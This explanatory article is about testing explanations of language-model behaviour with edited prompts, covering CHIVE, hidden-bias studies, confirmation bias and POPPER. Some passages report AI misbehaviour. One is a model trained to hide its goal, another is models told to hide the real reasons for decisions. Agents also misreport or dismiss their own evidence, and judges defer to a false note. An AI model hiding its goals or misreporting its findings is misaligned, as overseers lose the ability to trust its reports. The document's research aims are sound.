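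Editing a prompt lets us change one of the two features without changing the other. The table shows the invented model's warning rate on one question and three edited versions of it.

| Prompt | Medical? | Number? | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can I take 400 mg of ibuprofen before a run? | Yes | Yes | 80% |
| Can I take ibuprofen before a run? | Yes | No | 20% |
| Can I take 400 ml of shampoo on a flight? | No | Yes | 80% |
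| Can I take shampoo on a flight? | No | No | 20% |

Deleting the dose cuts warnings from 80% to 20%, while changing the topic and keeping the number changes nothing. The quantity being measured is

effect of a feature = behaviour rate with it − behaviour rate without it, with the rest of the prompt unchanged.

Editing the number changes the rate by 60 points under either topic, while editing the topic doesn't change it. Comparing users' medical and non-medical prompts also gives a difference in rates, but those two sets of prompts differ in many ways at once.

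A single edit can still mislead. Suppose another model warns 80% of the time if a prompt contains a number or names a medicine. Deleting the dose from the first question has no effect because the medicine is still there, and swapping the medicine for shampoo has no effect because the number is still there. Someone who tried only these two edits would wrongly conclude that neither feature matters. To find the rule, they would have to remove both at once, or add each one to a prompt that had neither.

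### The CHIVE pipeline

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues automated this kind of experiment. Their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps.

1. **Sample.** The target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from WildChat, 30 times each.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and rates how unexpected the behaviour is on a scale from 1 to 5. A behaviour goes forward if it scores at least 3 and appears in at least 30% of the responses. Opus also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behaviour, and nobody changes the question after that.
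3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses, and a separate judge answers the fixed question about each one. The agent makes 10 to 15 edits in the runs that produce evaluation data, and 5 to 8 in cheaper runs.
4. **Verify.** A judge scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. For evaluation data, an investigation survives if the average of five such scores is at least 8.

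The fixed question stops the agent from redefining the behaviour to suit its explanation. A small bias remains because the original behaviour rate comes from the same 30 responses that the screener flagged. That rate will tend to be slightly too high, so an edit with no effect may seem to reduce the behaviour a little.

Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the resulting explanations to be partly wrong or to leave out important causes, so they don't treat them as the truth. Instead, they score narrower claims that one particular edit changes the behaviour rate by at least 30 points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard everything in between.

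The wide gap protects the labels from noise. Suppose an edit has no effect on a behaviour that appears half the time. With 30 responses before the edit and 30 after, chance would produce a change of 50 points or more only about once in 7,000 attempts. It would produce a change of more than 15 points in about a quarter of attempts, but nearly all of those would fall in the discarded range. The drawback is that rare behaviours are excluded, because even eliminating a behaviour with a 30% rate changes the rate by only 30 points.

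Three filters then remove claims that would make poor test questions. For Gemma-3-27B, 1,408 investigations yielded 4,433 claims. An LLM judge removed those with a vague mechanism, such as a combination of story elements that somehow leads to a particular character's name. The researchers also balanced the true and false claims, which left 1,637. Next, an agent repeated each edit from a written description and kept the 1,433 claims whose result it could reproduce. Finally, a judge removed claims whose edits changed more than one factor, leaving 1,294.

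One claim in eight failed the second filter, although every claim had already passed the thresholds. Edits with descriptions such as "remove this character from the story" can be worded in different ways, and some effects evidently depended on the wording.

An investigation for the evaluation data cost about $1.90 in Opus fees: $0.20 for screening, $0.96 for the experiments and $0.75 for verification. This excludes the cost of running the target model. Karvonen and colleagues think one verification score would work as well as five, which would lower the total to about $1.30. At that price, a company could check the explanation of any odd response that worried it, but not of every response its model gives.

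### A function with misleading names

In one of CHIVE's cases, Gemma misstates the range of the computer function mentioned earlier, randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from zero up to but not including "max", then adds "min". With the inputs 10 and 2, it picks a number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so the result lies between 2 and 11, but Gemma said it lies between 2 and 9. Gemma made this kind of error in 26 of 30 responses, and in 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

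| Edit | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename the parameters "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename them "multiplier" and "offset" | 10% |
| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Remove the surrounding program | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |
| Ask Gemma to find bugs in the function | 43% |

The renaming edits show that the names affect how often the error occurs, because the arithmetic stays the same and the error becomes more common as the names look more like limits. The further claim in the explanation, that the names "override" Gemma's reasoning, is an interpretation, because the edits don't show what happens inside the model.

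The agent's report also lists three explanations as refuted. It is right about the first, that the surrounding program confuses Gemma, because the error was about as common without the program. With the comment on the parameters, the error appeared in only four fewer responses out of 30, a difference that could be due to chance.

The third explanation is that Gemma notices the problem but avoids mentioning a bug to seem helpful. When the agent asked Gemma to find bugs, the error rate fell from 87% to 43%. A fall that large would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times, yet the report marks the explanation "refuted" because the error persisted "at a substantial rate". Under the pipeline's own thresholds, an explanation tested by a 44-point change should be classed as neither true nor false.

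The result doesn't support the explanation either. Asking Gemma to find bugs gives it permission to criticise, but also a reason to check the arithmetic more carefully. Asking it to work through the arithmetic, without mentioning bugs, would help to tell the two apart. If the error fell just as much, extra care would be enough to explain the change. The agent assumed that only one explanation could be right, and after finding a strong cause, it dismissed a weaker effect that it had measured itself. Anyone who read only the report's conclusions would wrongly conclude that asking Gemma to find bugs makes no difference.

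### Thinking of a cause and choosing one

Experiments like these are useful because even a strong model can misjudge a cause when it only reads the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a claim about an edit, and asked it for the probability that the claim was true. On Gemma's claims, Opus correctly judged 73% of the true ones and 74% of the false ones. The false claims are hard because each describes a cause that the investigating agent had thought worth testing.

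Three tools that read a model's internal activity didn't improve on this. They were an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about that activity; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes the activity at a chosen word; and a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool Jiang and colleagues used to compare models. The predictor could consult its tool up to five times per claim. The table shows each predictor's AUC for telling true claims from false ones, where guessing scores 0.50.

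| Evidence | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| With activation oracle | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The tools usually detected both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never a connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output included the causal link for three of the 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour.

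In one case, Gemma had to introduce a tabloid story titled "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected", and it invented an account of the actor's secret charity work. Changing "Crew" to "Fans" removed the charity work from Gemma's introduction. The tool's descriptions mentioned philanthropy but did not connect it to the word "Crew", and Opus lowered its estimate of the probability that the edit would matter from 34% to 20%.

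The same kinds of tool have helped agents find implanted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that an implanted behaviour stands out as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is usually one ordinary part of the prompt among many. They also point out that researchers don't need to predict the result of an edit when they can run it. The failure matters more when no clean edit exists, for example when researchers want to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.

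Karvonen and colleagues doubt that hypotheses are in short supply, although supporters of these tools often say that the tools are valuable for suggesting them. Two older Claude models could usually guess four published causes that the natural-language autoencoder's developers had presented as findings the tool helped them make. The hardest of the four to guess was that a model writing a couplet plans its second rhyme in advance. Even this was among Claude Opus 4.1's first three guesses in 8 of 10 lists, although it came first in only 2. Since the right cause is often already on the list, the harder job is to tell it from the others.

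### From one prompt to thousands

CHIVE explains a model's behaviour on one prompt. Testing a general rule about how a model treats job applicants requires making the same edit to many applications and combining the results in a statistical test. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built such a test to find features that change a model's decisions without appearing among the reasons it gives. They applied it to seven models that had to accept or reject job, loan or university applications.

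For each task, OpenAI's o3 read 30 applications and proposed "concepts", or features that might influence a biased decision-maker. It didn't see any of the target models' decisions, so its proposals were informed guesses. Another LLM then wrote two versions of each application, one with the concept and one without it, and the target model decided on both. These tests used 766 to 2,500 applications per concept, so the 30 that o3 had read could hardly affect the result.

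The researchers analysed the pairs with McNemar's test, which ignores every application that gets the same decision in both versions. Suppose a model decides on 1,000 pairs and changes its decision in 100 of them, accepting 65 applicants only with the concept and 35 only without it. If the concept made no difference, random changes should go each way about equally often. The test statistic is

(65 − 35)² ÷ (65 + 35) = 9,

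which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.3%. The size of the effect is (65 − 35) ÷ 1,000, or three percentage points.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the same model had accepted 53% of 1,000 applicants with the concept and 50% of 1,000 different applicants without it, the p-value would be about 18%, because differences between the applicants would hide an effect of three points. This probably explains why 17 of Arcuschin and colleagues' 52 findings have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, even though all 52 passed the paired test. The intervals come from a formula for two independent groups, which ignores the pairing.

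The invented result, with a p-value of 0.3%, would not pass the test used for Gemma 3 12B's hiring decisions. Because 82 concepts reached that test, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 5% ÷ 82, or about 0.06%. The same proportions in 2,000 pairs would pass, with a statistic of 18 and a p-value of about 0.002%.

### Stopping early without fooling oneself

Running every concept on every application is expensive, so the researchers began with about 200 applications, added more in stages and checked the result after each stage. Repeated checks make false positives more likely. When there is no effect, someone who checks the data five times at equal intervals, and stops as soon as the p-value drops below 5%, will still report one about 14% of the time.

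The remedy, which comes from clinical trials and bears the names of O'Brien and Fleming, is to demand much stronger evidence at the start. If t is the share of the data used so far, the threshold is

2 × (1 − Φ(z ÷ √t)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and z is the value needed at the end. For a final threshold of 5%, z is 1.96. The threshold is then about 0.009% after a quarter of the data and 0.6% after half. Combined with the correction for 82 concepts, the halfway threshold is roughly one in 800,000, so only a very lopsided result can end a test early.

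The researchers also stopped testing a concept if at least 25 decisions had changed and simulations put its chance of reaching significance below 1%. Together, the two stopping rules saved about a third of the cost. The experiments on all seven models cost about $5,000 in total, or $97 per finding.

### How many proposals survived

The proposer wrote 647 concepts for the three tasks. The researchers removed 91 duplicates and 235 concepts whose edits changed too many other things. Pairing the remaining 321 concepts with each of the seven target models gave 2,247 combinations.

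| Outcome | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped because the model cited the concept as a reason | 1,836 | 82% |
| No significant effect | 359 | 16% |
| Significant effect that the model did not cite | 52 | 2% |

More than 2% of the proposals were true. Arcuschin and colleagues wanted only hidden influences, so they dropped any concept the model cited in more than 30% of the relevant responses, and many of the dropped concepts had large effects. In one test, moving an applicant's address to the employer's city raised acceptance by 20 points, but the model discussed the location every time.

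Setting those combinations aside leaves 411, of which 52 passed, or about one in eight. This is a fairer pass rate for o3's guesses, but it is probably too low because the test misses small effects. With typical sample sizes, it could reliably detect only effects of at least about four to five points. In a separate experiment on hiring, Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate was 2.2 to 3.1 points higher when applicants offered to relocate, in each of three sets of edits. The researchers had chosen that concept from those without a significant effect. The 52 findings also cover only about 30 concepts, most of them different ways of signalling gender, race or ethnicity.

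To check the method against known answers, Arcuschin and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B secret instructions to favour or reject certain applicants and hide the reason. The pipeline found 34 of the 40 implanted biases and got the direction of each right. It missed the other six because the judge wrongly marked the model as having cited the concept. Every test case contained a bias, so the experiment does not measure the false positive rate.

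### "Favors Male" findings that favour women

Several surviving concepts have titles such as "Favors Male", although the models favoured women. The proposer had to give each concept a direction, which determined the version of an application that the software treated as positive. The reported effect is the acceptance rate for that version minus the rate for the other, so a negative number means that the effect runs in the opposite direction to the title.

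| Concept title | Task and model | Effect in points | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favors male | Hiring, Claude Sonnet 4 | −5.1 | Women |
| Favors White-sounding (name) | Admissions, Gemma 3 12B | −5.8 | Applicants with minority-sounding names |
| Favors Majority religion | Loans, Claude Sonnet 4 | −3.7 | Members of minority religions |
| Favors Female | Admissions, QwQ-32B | +6.0 | Women |

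McNemar's test, as used here, only checks whether the changed decisions lean in either direction. A concept can therefore pass just as easily when its title gives the wrong direction. Excluding Grok 4.1 Fast, which openly discussed most of these factors, the other six models produced 22 findings about gender and 21 about race or ethnicity. All 22 favoured women and all 21 favoured minority applicants. Someone who read only the surviving titles would wrongly conclude that several models favour men and white applicants.

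Even with the sign corrected, the edits don't explain where the preference came from. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for discrimination, but they have no direct evidence for this. Their hiring task also used only one job description, for a software engineer, so the preference for women might be different for nurses.

### Edits that change too much

Edited prompts can separate a cause from a coincidence only if each edit changes nothing beyond what its description says. Before running any tests, Arcuschin and colleagues had an LLM judge check samples of the edited pairs. It rejected 235 of the 556 concepts left after duplicates were removed, and 65% of those in the hiring task.

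The rejected edits show how hard it is to change only one thing in a CV. To make a CV shorter, the editing LLM removed accomplishments. To test for a preference for elite universities, it replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a two-year degree from a community college, which changed the level of the degree as well as the prestige. When it made applicants older, it also gave them more experience. A model that preferred the longer CV, the Harvard degree or the older applicant might have been choosing the better-qualified applicant.

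Edits that pass this check can still leave the cause unclear. QwQ-32B's acceptance rate rose by four percentage points when CVs mentioned Spanish, although the job didn't require it. The cause might be a preference for people who speak a second language, or for something the model associates with Spanish speakers. To distinguish these, the researchers tested other languages on four different models, using about 200 applications each. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while the effects of French and German ranged from −2.5 to +2 and those of Mandarin from 0 to 5.5. This is some evidence against a general preference for second languages, but none of these effects survived the full procedure, and QwQ-32B was not among the four models.

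### Looser rules for accepting an explanation

Projects vary greatly in how strict their statistics are. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) looks for biases in LLM judges that choose the better of two answers. A second LLM rewrites the worse answer to appeal to a suspected bias, such as a preference for novelty. *BiasScope* counts the bias as confirmed if the judge's errors on the test set then increase by any margin.

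This rule confirmed between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven models, but close to half of all proposals would pass even if the rewriting had no systematic effect. The confirmed biases raised the error rate by 6.9 points on average, but this was measured on the same test set used to select them, and only biases that raised it were kept. Some large increases, such as the average of 10.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B, probably reflect real weaknesses. The longest list of biases is less convincing because it is for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was already close to guessing, with an error rate of 48.6% before any rewriting.

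*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains reward models, which guide the training of chatbots by scoring responses. Given two responses to the same prompt, an explainer names a feature that might account for the higher score. An LLM then adds the feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the addition raises the score and the removal lowers it.

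GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests 35% to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model. Explainers that He and colleagues trained on the results of earlier tests passed 38% to 48% of the time. Requiring both tests helps because a careless edit that happens to improve one response is less likely to damage the other in the matching way. But even a small change in the right direction counts, and a pass still depends on the edit changing only what it was meant to change.

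In one example, the prompt is "Why can cattle fly?" and the proposed feature is answering directly before giving context. The lower-scoring response muddled the facts by suggesting that cattle have wings but can't naturally fly. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the front raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0, but the edit made the response clearer and more accurate as well as more direct. Removing the direct opening from the other response, which was correct throughout, lowered its score from 7.1 to 5.8. This smaller change is better evidence for the explanation because the edited response still said that cattle can't fly.

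## Do explainers look for cases that would prove them wrong?

An edited prompt can expose a false rule only if someone tries the right edit. An explainer that believes the medical rule might replace ibuprofen with aspirin, then 400 mg with 300 mg, and get the same warnings each time. It would become more confident, although neither edit could have distinguished the medical rule from the rule about numbers. Psychologists have studied people's habit of testing a rule only on cases that fit it since 1960.

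### The 2-4-6 task

In 1960, Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three numbers, or triples, and hearing whether each one fitted. The rule was that the numbers increase. People tended to think of something narrower, such as "increasing by 2", and to try triples such as 6, 8, 10, which fitted both their guess and the actual rule. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that only six people got the rule right at their first announcement, although 21 found it eventually. Those six had proposed, on average, 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every one that agreed with it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

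Wason's result became the standard example of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that psychologists had confused negative tests, which try cases where one's rule predicts "no", with attempts to prove the rule wrong. Whether a negative test is the best way to prove a rule wrong depends on how the guessed rule relates to the true one.

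Suppose the guess is "increasing by 2" and the true rule is "increasing". Every triple that increases by 2 also increases, so positive tests such as 6, 8, 10 or 100, 102, 104 will always get a "yes" and can never refute the guess. The negative test 2, 4, 7 refutes it, because the guess predicts "no" and the answer is "yes".

If the true rule is instead "consecutive even numbers", the same guess, "numbers that increase by 2", is too broad. The positive test 1, 3, 5 refutes it, because the answer is "no". Negative tests can't reveal the mistake. Any triple that doesn't increase by 2 also fails to be three consecutive even numbers, so the answer is always "no", as the guess predicts.

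| True rule | The guess "increasing by 2" is | Triples that refute the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Too narrow | 2, 4, 7 (negative test) |
| Consecutive even numbers | Too broad | 1, 3, 5 (positive test) |
| Three even numbers | Partly right | 1, 3, 5 (positive test) or 4, 6, 2 (negative test) |

### Which test is more likely to find the mistake

A player can't know in advance whether a guess is too narrow or too broad, but Klayman and Ha show how to estimate which kind of test is more likely to refute it. Suppose a model shows some behaviour on 100 of 1,000 prompts, and an explainer's rule also picks out 100 prompts, 70 of them correctly. A positive test, on a random prompt that the rule picks out, refutes the rule 30% of the time. A negative test, on a random prompt from the 900 that the rule leaves out, refutes it only 3.3% of the time, because only 30 of those prompts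 show the behaviour.

If the rule covers about as many prompts as the behaviour does, and t is the share of prompts that show the behaviour, then

chance that a positive test refutes ÷ chance that a negative test refutes = (1 − t) ÷ t.

When a behaviour appears on 10% of prompts (t = 10%), positive tests are nine times as likely as negative tests to expose an error. They are the better choice whenever the behaviour appears on fewer than half of the prompts, which is probably true of most odd behaviours that people want explained. The formula stops working when the rule is much narrower than the behaviour, which is how Wason designed his task.

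The medical rule in the invented example only partly overlaps with the true one, so both positive and negative tests can refute it. The question about ibuprofen and coffee is a positive test that does so, and the question about the train to Leeds is a negative one. But positive tests that all mention a dose can't refute the rule. Klayman and Ha describe the same fault in studies of interviewing. People asked to find out whether someone was an extrovert tended to ask how that person would liven up a party, which introverts and extroverts answer in much the same way. A test is useful when the rule and some plausible rival predict different results.

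Randomness complicates this because even the best possible rule sometimes fails, so a single failure no longer refutes a rule. In that case, Klayman and Ha advise choosing the test where the rule's expected failure rate is furthest above the unavoidable rate, which is 20% for the warning model. The medical rule also fails 20% of the time on questions with doses, so those questions can't show that it is wrong. It fails 80% of the time on the coffee question, which is therefore a better test.

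### Language models at the same task

Jhaveri and colleagues turned Wason's task into a game for LLMs. Each game starts with a triple that fits four rules, one of which is the hidden rule. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". In each of 45 turns, the LLM states its current guess, proposes a triple and is told whether the triple fits the hidden rule. They report results for eight models, three of which were run both with and without written reasoning, making eleven configurations. Each configuration played 80 games under each set of instructions.

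To measure confirmation bias, another LLM translated every guess into a short computer program. Running the program on the next proposed triple showed whether the triple agreed with the guess or contradicted it. The measure is

number of tests that contradict the guess ÷ number of tests that agree with it.

A lower ratio means more bias. With the ordinary instructions, all eleven scored below 1, from 0.14 for Qwen3-32B with reasoning to 0.72 for Qwen3-14B without it. A ratio of 0.14 means that only about one test in eight contradicts the guess.

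The researchers then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. Under Think-in-Opposites, the player picks one property of the last triple and proposes a new triple with the opposite property. Under Dual-Goal, the player looks for two rules, DAX and MED, where MED covers every triple that DAX doesn't. Klayman and Ha discuss the original 1980 experiment with this wording, in which people made even fewer negative tests than usual but solved the task far more often. Participants tested each rule with cases that should fit it, and a positive test of MED is also a negative test of DAX.

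Jhaveri and colleagues report that success rates rose from 42% to 56% on average. These figures match the averages for the six runs with reasoning. The averages for the other five runs, calculated from the same results, are less encouraging.

| Runs | Ordinary instructions | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

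Models that ran a higher share of contradicting tests tended to succeed more often. But bias can't fully explain the differences in success, because turning on reasoning raised success while making the bias worse. Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 6% to 21% as its ratio fell from 0.35 to 0.15, and the two larger Qwen3 models showed the same pattern. The instructions also made models write more, and reasoning length increased in nine of the ten comparisons where it was measured, so some of the gain might come from extra thought. Extra thought probably doesn't account for all of it, since Dual-Goal raised Qwen3-14B's success rate from 34% to 58% with almost no extra writing.

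The scoring is lenient because a game counts as a success if any guess is right, even if the LLM drops the right rule on the next turn. An explainer, by contrast, has to decide which of its guesses to report.

### Training the habit in

Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to train models to use the better habit without being instructed to. They collected 72,000 test turns from games played under Think-in-Opposites, removed that instruction from the prompts, and trained models to imitate the turns. Models trained on their own improved play did about as well without the instruction as they had with it. The largest gain came from training Qwen3-8B on the play of a larger model that had the instruction, which nearly tripled Qwen3-8B's success rate.

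The training carried over to the task GX-Chen and colleagues had used to study AND and OR rules, in which objects turn on a machine. Models trained only on number triples did better at it than the original models, though not as well as models that received the instruction directly. The trained models also got better at correcting mistakes in mathematics. After up to five further attempts, the trained Qwen3-8B had solved 60% of the problems from a 2025 competition, compared with 33% for the original. Gains for the 32B model were small and could be due to chance. In the mathematics test, the researchers told the model whenever its answer was wrong, but an explainer doesn't get that information.

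### FalsifyBench

The 2-4-6 task is probably in the training data of many LLMs, so *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers with words. The player, an LLM, is given three examples, such as "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", and has to find the hidden category, in this case "animal". All three examples are vertebrates, a narrower category, so the natural first guess is too specific. On each of its 20 turns, the player either tests three new items or announces an answer. A second copy of the same LLM judges whether the items fit the category.

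Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat won 75% and GPT-5-Nano won 12%. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the models that don't reason at length, won 41%. Most of those models made positive tests 66% to 82% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-5.2-Chat. In a statistical model of all the games, each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of positive tests was associated with about one-third lower odds of winning. Errors by the judging copy made little difference.

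The design should produce this result, since a positive test can't refute a guess that is too narrow. Bertolazzi and colleagues had GPT-5-Mini compare each guess with the answer, and for almost every model the guess was too narrow on more than half of the turns. They also counted how often a test refuted the current guess. GPT-OSS-20B had the highest rate, at 59% of its tests, but GPT-5.2-Chat, whose rate was 49.5%, won more games. After refuting a guess, a player still has to think of a better one.

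In failed games, the models often drifted towards superficial properties of the words, such as "all items start with the letter a" or "all items have exactly three vowels". At least one such guess appeared in 23 of GPT-5.2-Chat's 25 failed games and in 41 of GLM-5's 42. These guesses may partly result from failure rather than cause it. A failed game lasts longer than a quick win, so there are more chances for at least one strange guess, and a player that has run out of sensible categories may turn to spelling. The weakest models showed no significant difference in such guesses between the games they won and the games they lost.

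When the obvious triggers have failed, an explainer may likewise report that a model adds a warning when the prompt has an even number of words, a rule that will quite often fit a handful of examples by chance.

### How far the games resemble explaining a model

Both games start from an unusually specific example, so players do better when they test cases their guess excludes. Explainers of real systems also make the opposite mistake of proposing a rule that is too broad. The agents that Schwettmann and colleagues tested on FIND described a function as returning a country's capital and missed the exception for South America. Only a positive test with a South American country could have refuted that description. Training an explainer to prefer negative tests might make such errors more common.

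The feedback differs too. In the games, one answer is enough to refute a guess, whereas a rule that describes a language model well may still fail in one reply out of five. FalsifyBench also tells the player when its answer is correct. Nobody can tell an explainer that, and the behaviour may have no short, exact rule to find. It's also easy to construct a triple that breaks one property and keeps the others, but an edit to a prompt often changes several things at once.

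The resemblance is closest in the tendency to stick with early guesses. In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that investigates a model trained to hide a goal. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal activity, but under realistic conditions it found the goal in only 13% of runs. Anthropic reports that it tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%, about what four independent attempts would achieve if someone could always recognise the right answer. Pooling gathers more first guesses, but it doesn't necessarily make any agent less likely to fixate on its own.

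### Searching for counterexamples

To test an explanation properly, one can combine these lessons in an adversarial search for counterexamples. The full procedure is a recommendation. Its steps come from different fields, and the cited studies test them separately, mostly on other tasks.

1. Freeze the rule. Write down its wording, what counts as the trigger and the behaviour, and what behaviour rates it implies.
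2. List what the rule forbids before collecting any new replies.
3. Sample prompts inside the rule, outside it and at its edge, where it's unclear whether the rule applies.
4. Give a second agent the job of breaking the rule, and reward it only for counterexamples that survive the next step.
5. Rerun each apparent counterexample several times, leaving out the reply that first drew attention to it.
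6. If any survive, narrow the rule or replace it.
7. Test the new version on fresh prompts, again inside, outside and at the edge.

For the warning model, the frozen rule might be that the model warns in more than half of its replies to any medical question and in fewer than half of its replies to any other question. "Medical" might mean about a symptom, drug or treatment for people. A medical question that draws warnings less than half the time would then break the rule, as would any other question that draws them more than half the time. Borderline questions include whether a dog can have aspirin and whether green tea helps people sleep.

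Suppose the second agent writes 50 medical questions and collects one reply to each. Even if every question had a warning rate of 80%, about ten replies would lack a warning by chance. The agent therefore collects ten new replies to each question whose first reply lacked one, and counts the question as a counterexample only if fewer than five of the new replies carry a warning. A question with a true warning rate of 80% would be counted 0.6% of the time, and one with a true rate of 20% would be counted 97% of the time.

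Longer searches need more reruns. An agent that tried 1,000 questions would start with about 200 chance failures, and on average 1.3 of them would survive ten reruns. With 20 reruns and the same requirement of fewer than half, the average falls to about 0.1. Without reruns, rewarding an agent for counterexamples would reward it for finding chance failures.

The coffee question remains a counterexample, so the explainer narrows its rule to "the model warns on medical questions that mention a dose". This new rule covers only some of the cases the true rule covers, just as "increasing by 2" covers only some increasing sequences. Every question it covers contains a number and draws warnings 80% of the time, so no positive test can refute it. An agent that stopped testing questions outside the rule at this point would declare it confirmed. The train question refutes it, because the rule doesn't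 cover that question and yet about eight replies out of ten contain warnings.

The explainer may now propose that the model warns when a prompt contains a number. The explainer drew this rule from the coffee and train questions, so testing it requires new prompts. These might include "Name 3 rivers in France" and "What should I call my cat?". Borderline cases would now include numbers written as words and chapter titles such as "Chapter IV". If the model warned about "3 rivers" but not "three rivers", the rule would need to mention digits.

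### What a failed search is worth

Suppose the second agent finds no counterexamples. The earlier bound of 3/n on how common exceptions could be doesn't apply, because it assumes a random sample of prompts and the agent chose prompts that seemed likely to break the rule. How strongly the failed search supports the rule depends on how good the agent is at finding counterexamples when they exist.

Researchers could measure this by giving the agent a mixture of true and false rules about models whose triggers they know. Suppose the agent rejects 80% of the false rules and, through noise or bad judgement, 5% of the true ones. If half of the rules were true, about 83% of the remaining rules are true. If the agent rejected only 40% of the false rules and the same 5% of the true ones, 61% of the remaining rules would be true, not much better than the 50% before the search.

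### POPPER and repeated tests

A long search also brings back the risk that an agent stops as soon as a result passes by chance. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system that lets an agent add tests one at a time and stop at any point while keeping the false positive rate below a chosen limit.

One agent turns a hypothesis into a specific experiment, seeing only the names and descriptions of the available data. An LLM judge rejects experiments that don't bear on the hypothesis. A second agent writes the code, runs the test and returns a p-value. The system converts each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages no more than 1 when there is no effect. With the version of the formula that matches the published example,

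e = 0.5 ÷ √p.

A p-value of 1 gives an e-value of 0.5, which counts slightly against an effect, and a p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5. The system multiplies the e-values together and declares the hypothesis supported once the product reaches 1 ÷ α, where α is the permitted false positive rate, so the threshold is 10 when α is 10%. If there is no effect, the product also averages no more than 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 10 is at most 10%, however many times the agent checks.

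Huang and colleagues illustrate this with the hypothesis that a gene called ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signal.

| Test | p-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Physical interactions between proteins | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Gene activity across tissues | 0.0088 | 2.67 |
| Inherited variants that affect the gene's activity | No result | – |
| Rare mutations and immune traits | 0.00047 | 30.78 |

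The final product matches the formula if the test without a result counts as another 0.5, so an experiment that fails to run makes the threshold harder to reach.

To measure false positives, the researchers shuffled the data so that no real relationships remained. With the false positive rate limited to 10%, POPPER wrongly supported 8% to 10% of hypotheses across three sets of problems. It supported 58% to 64% of the true ones. A standard way of combining p-values produced false positive rates of 17% to 31%. Removing the relevance judge raised POPPER's rates from about 8% to 30% or more on the two sets of biological problems.

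The guarantee also depends on the agents doing the statistics correctly. Most results come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, the false positive rate on the interleukin-2 problems was 78%. The most common cause of the POPPER failures the researchers examined was misreading a p-value (36%), followed by badly designed experiments (28%).

The system is named after Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that scientists should try to refute their theories, but it tries to refute the claim that there is no effect. It would accept the false medical rule, because warnings are 24 points more common on users' medical prompts than on their other prompts. With 100 prompts of each kind, a gap of that size gives a p-value of about 0.0007 and an e-value of about 19, so one test would be enough to pass the threshold of 10. The system would be correct to reject "no difference".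 This kind of error control protects an explainer against noise, but the explainer must also search for counterexamples to avoid settling on the wrong cause.

### Why a second agent should do the refuting

An agent can raise the right objection to its own conclusion and still dismiss it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro that had concluded that no model could exceed 85% accuracy on some artificial data it had made. The agent asked whether its data might be harder than real data and called this plausible. It then dismissed the possibility for three reasons that didn't address it, even though an earlier version of its data had allowed 100% accuracy.

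The order of work also matters. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) has an agent list every way a planned action could fail before it checks any of them. The paper's reason is that a model that raises and checks concerns in one loop tends to raise only those that seem easy to resolve. An explainer that lists in advance the results that would contradict its rule is less able to limit itself to easy checks.

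The agent trying to refute an explanation probably shouldn't know how confident the explainer is. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave LLM judges tools for checking other agents' work, along with a false note presented as authoritative but containing no evidence. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts a judge would otherwise have got right. Some judges checked the work and reached the right conclusion, but still deferred to the note. Others invented support for the note, or stopped checking at the first sign that it was correct. Simple countermeasures reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

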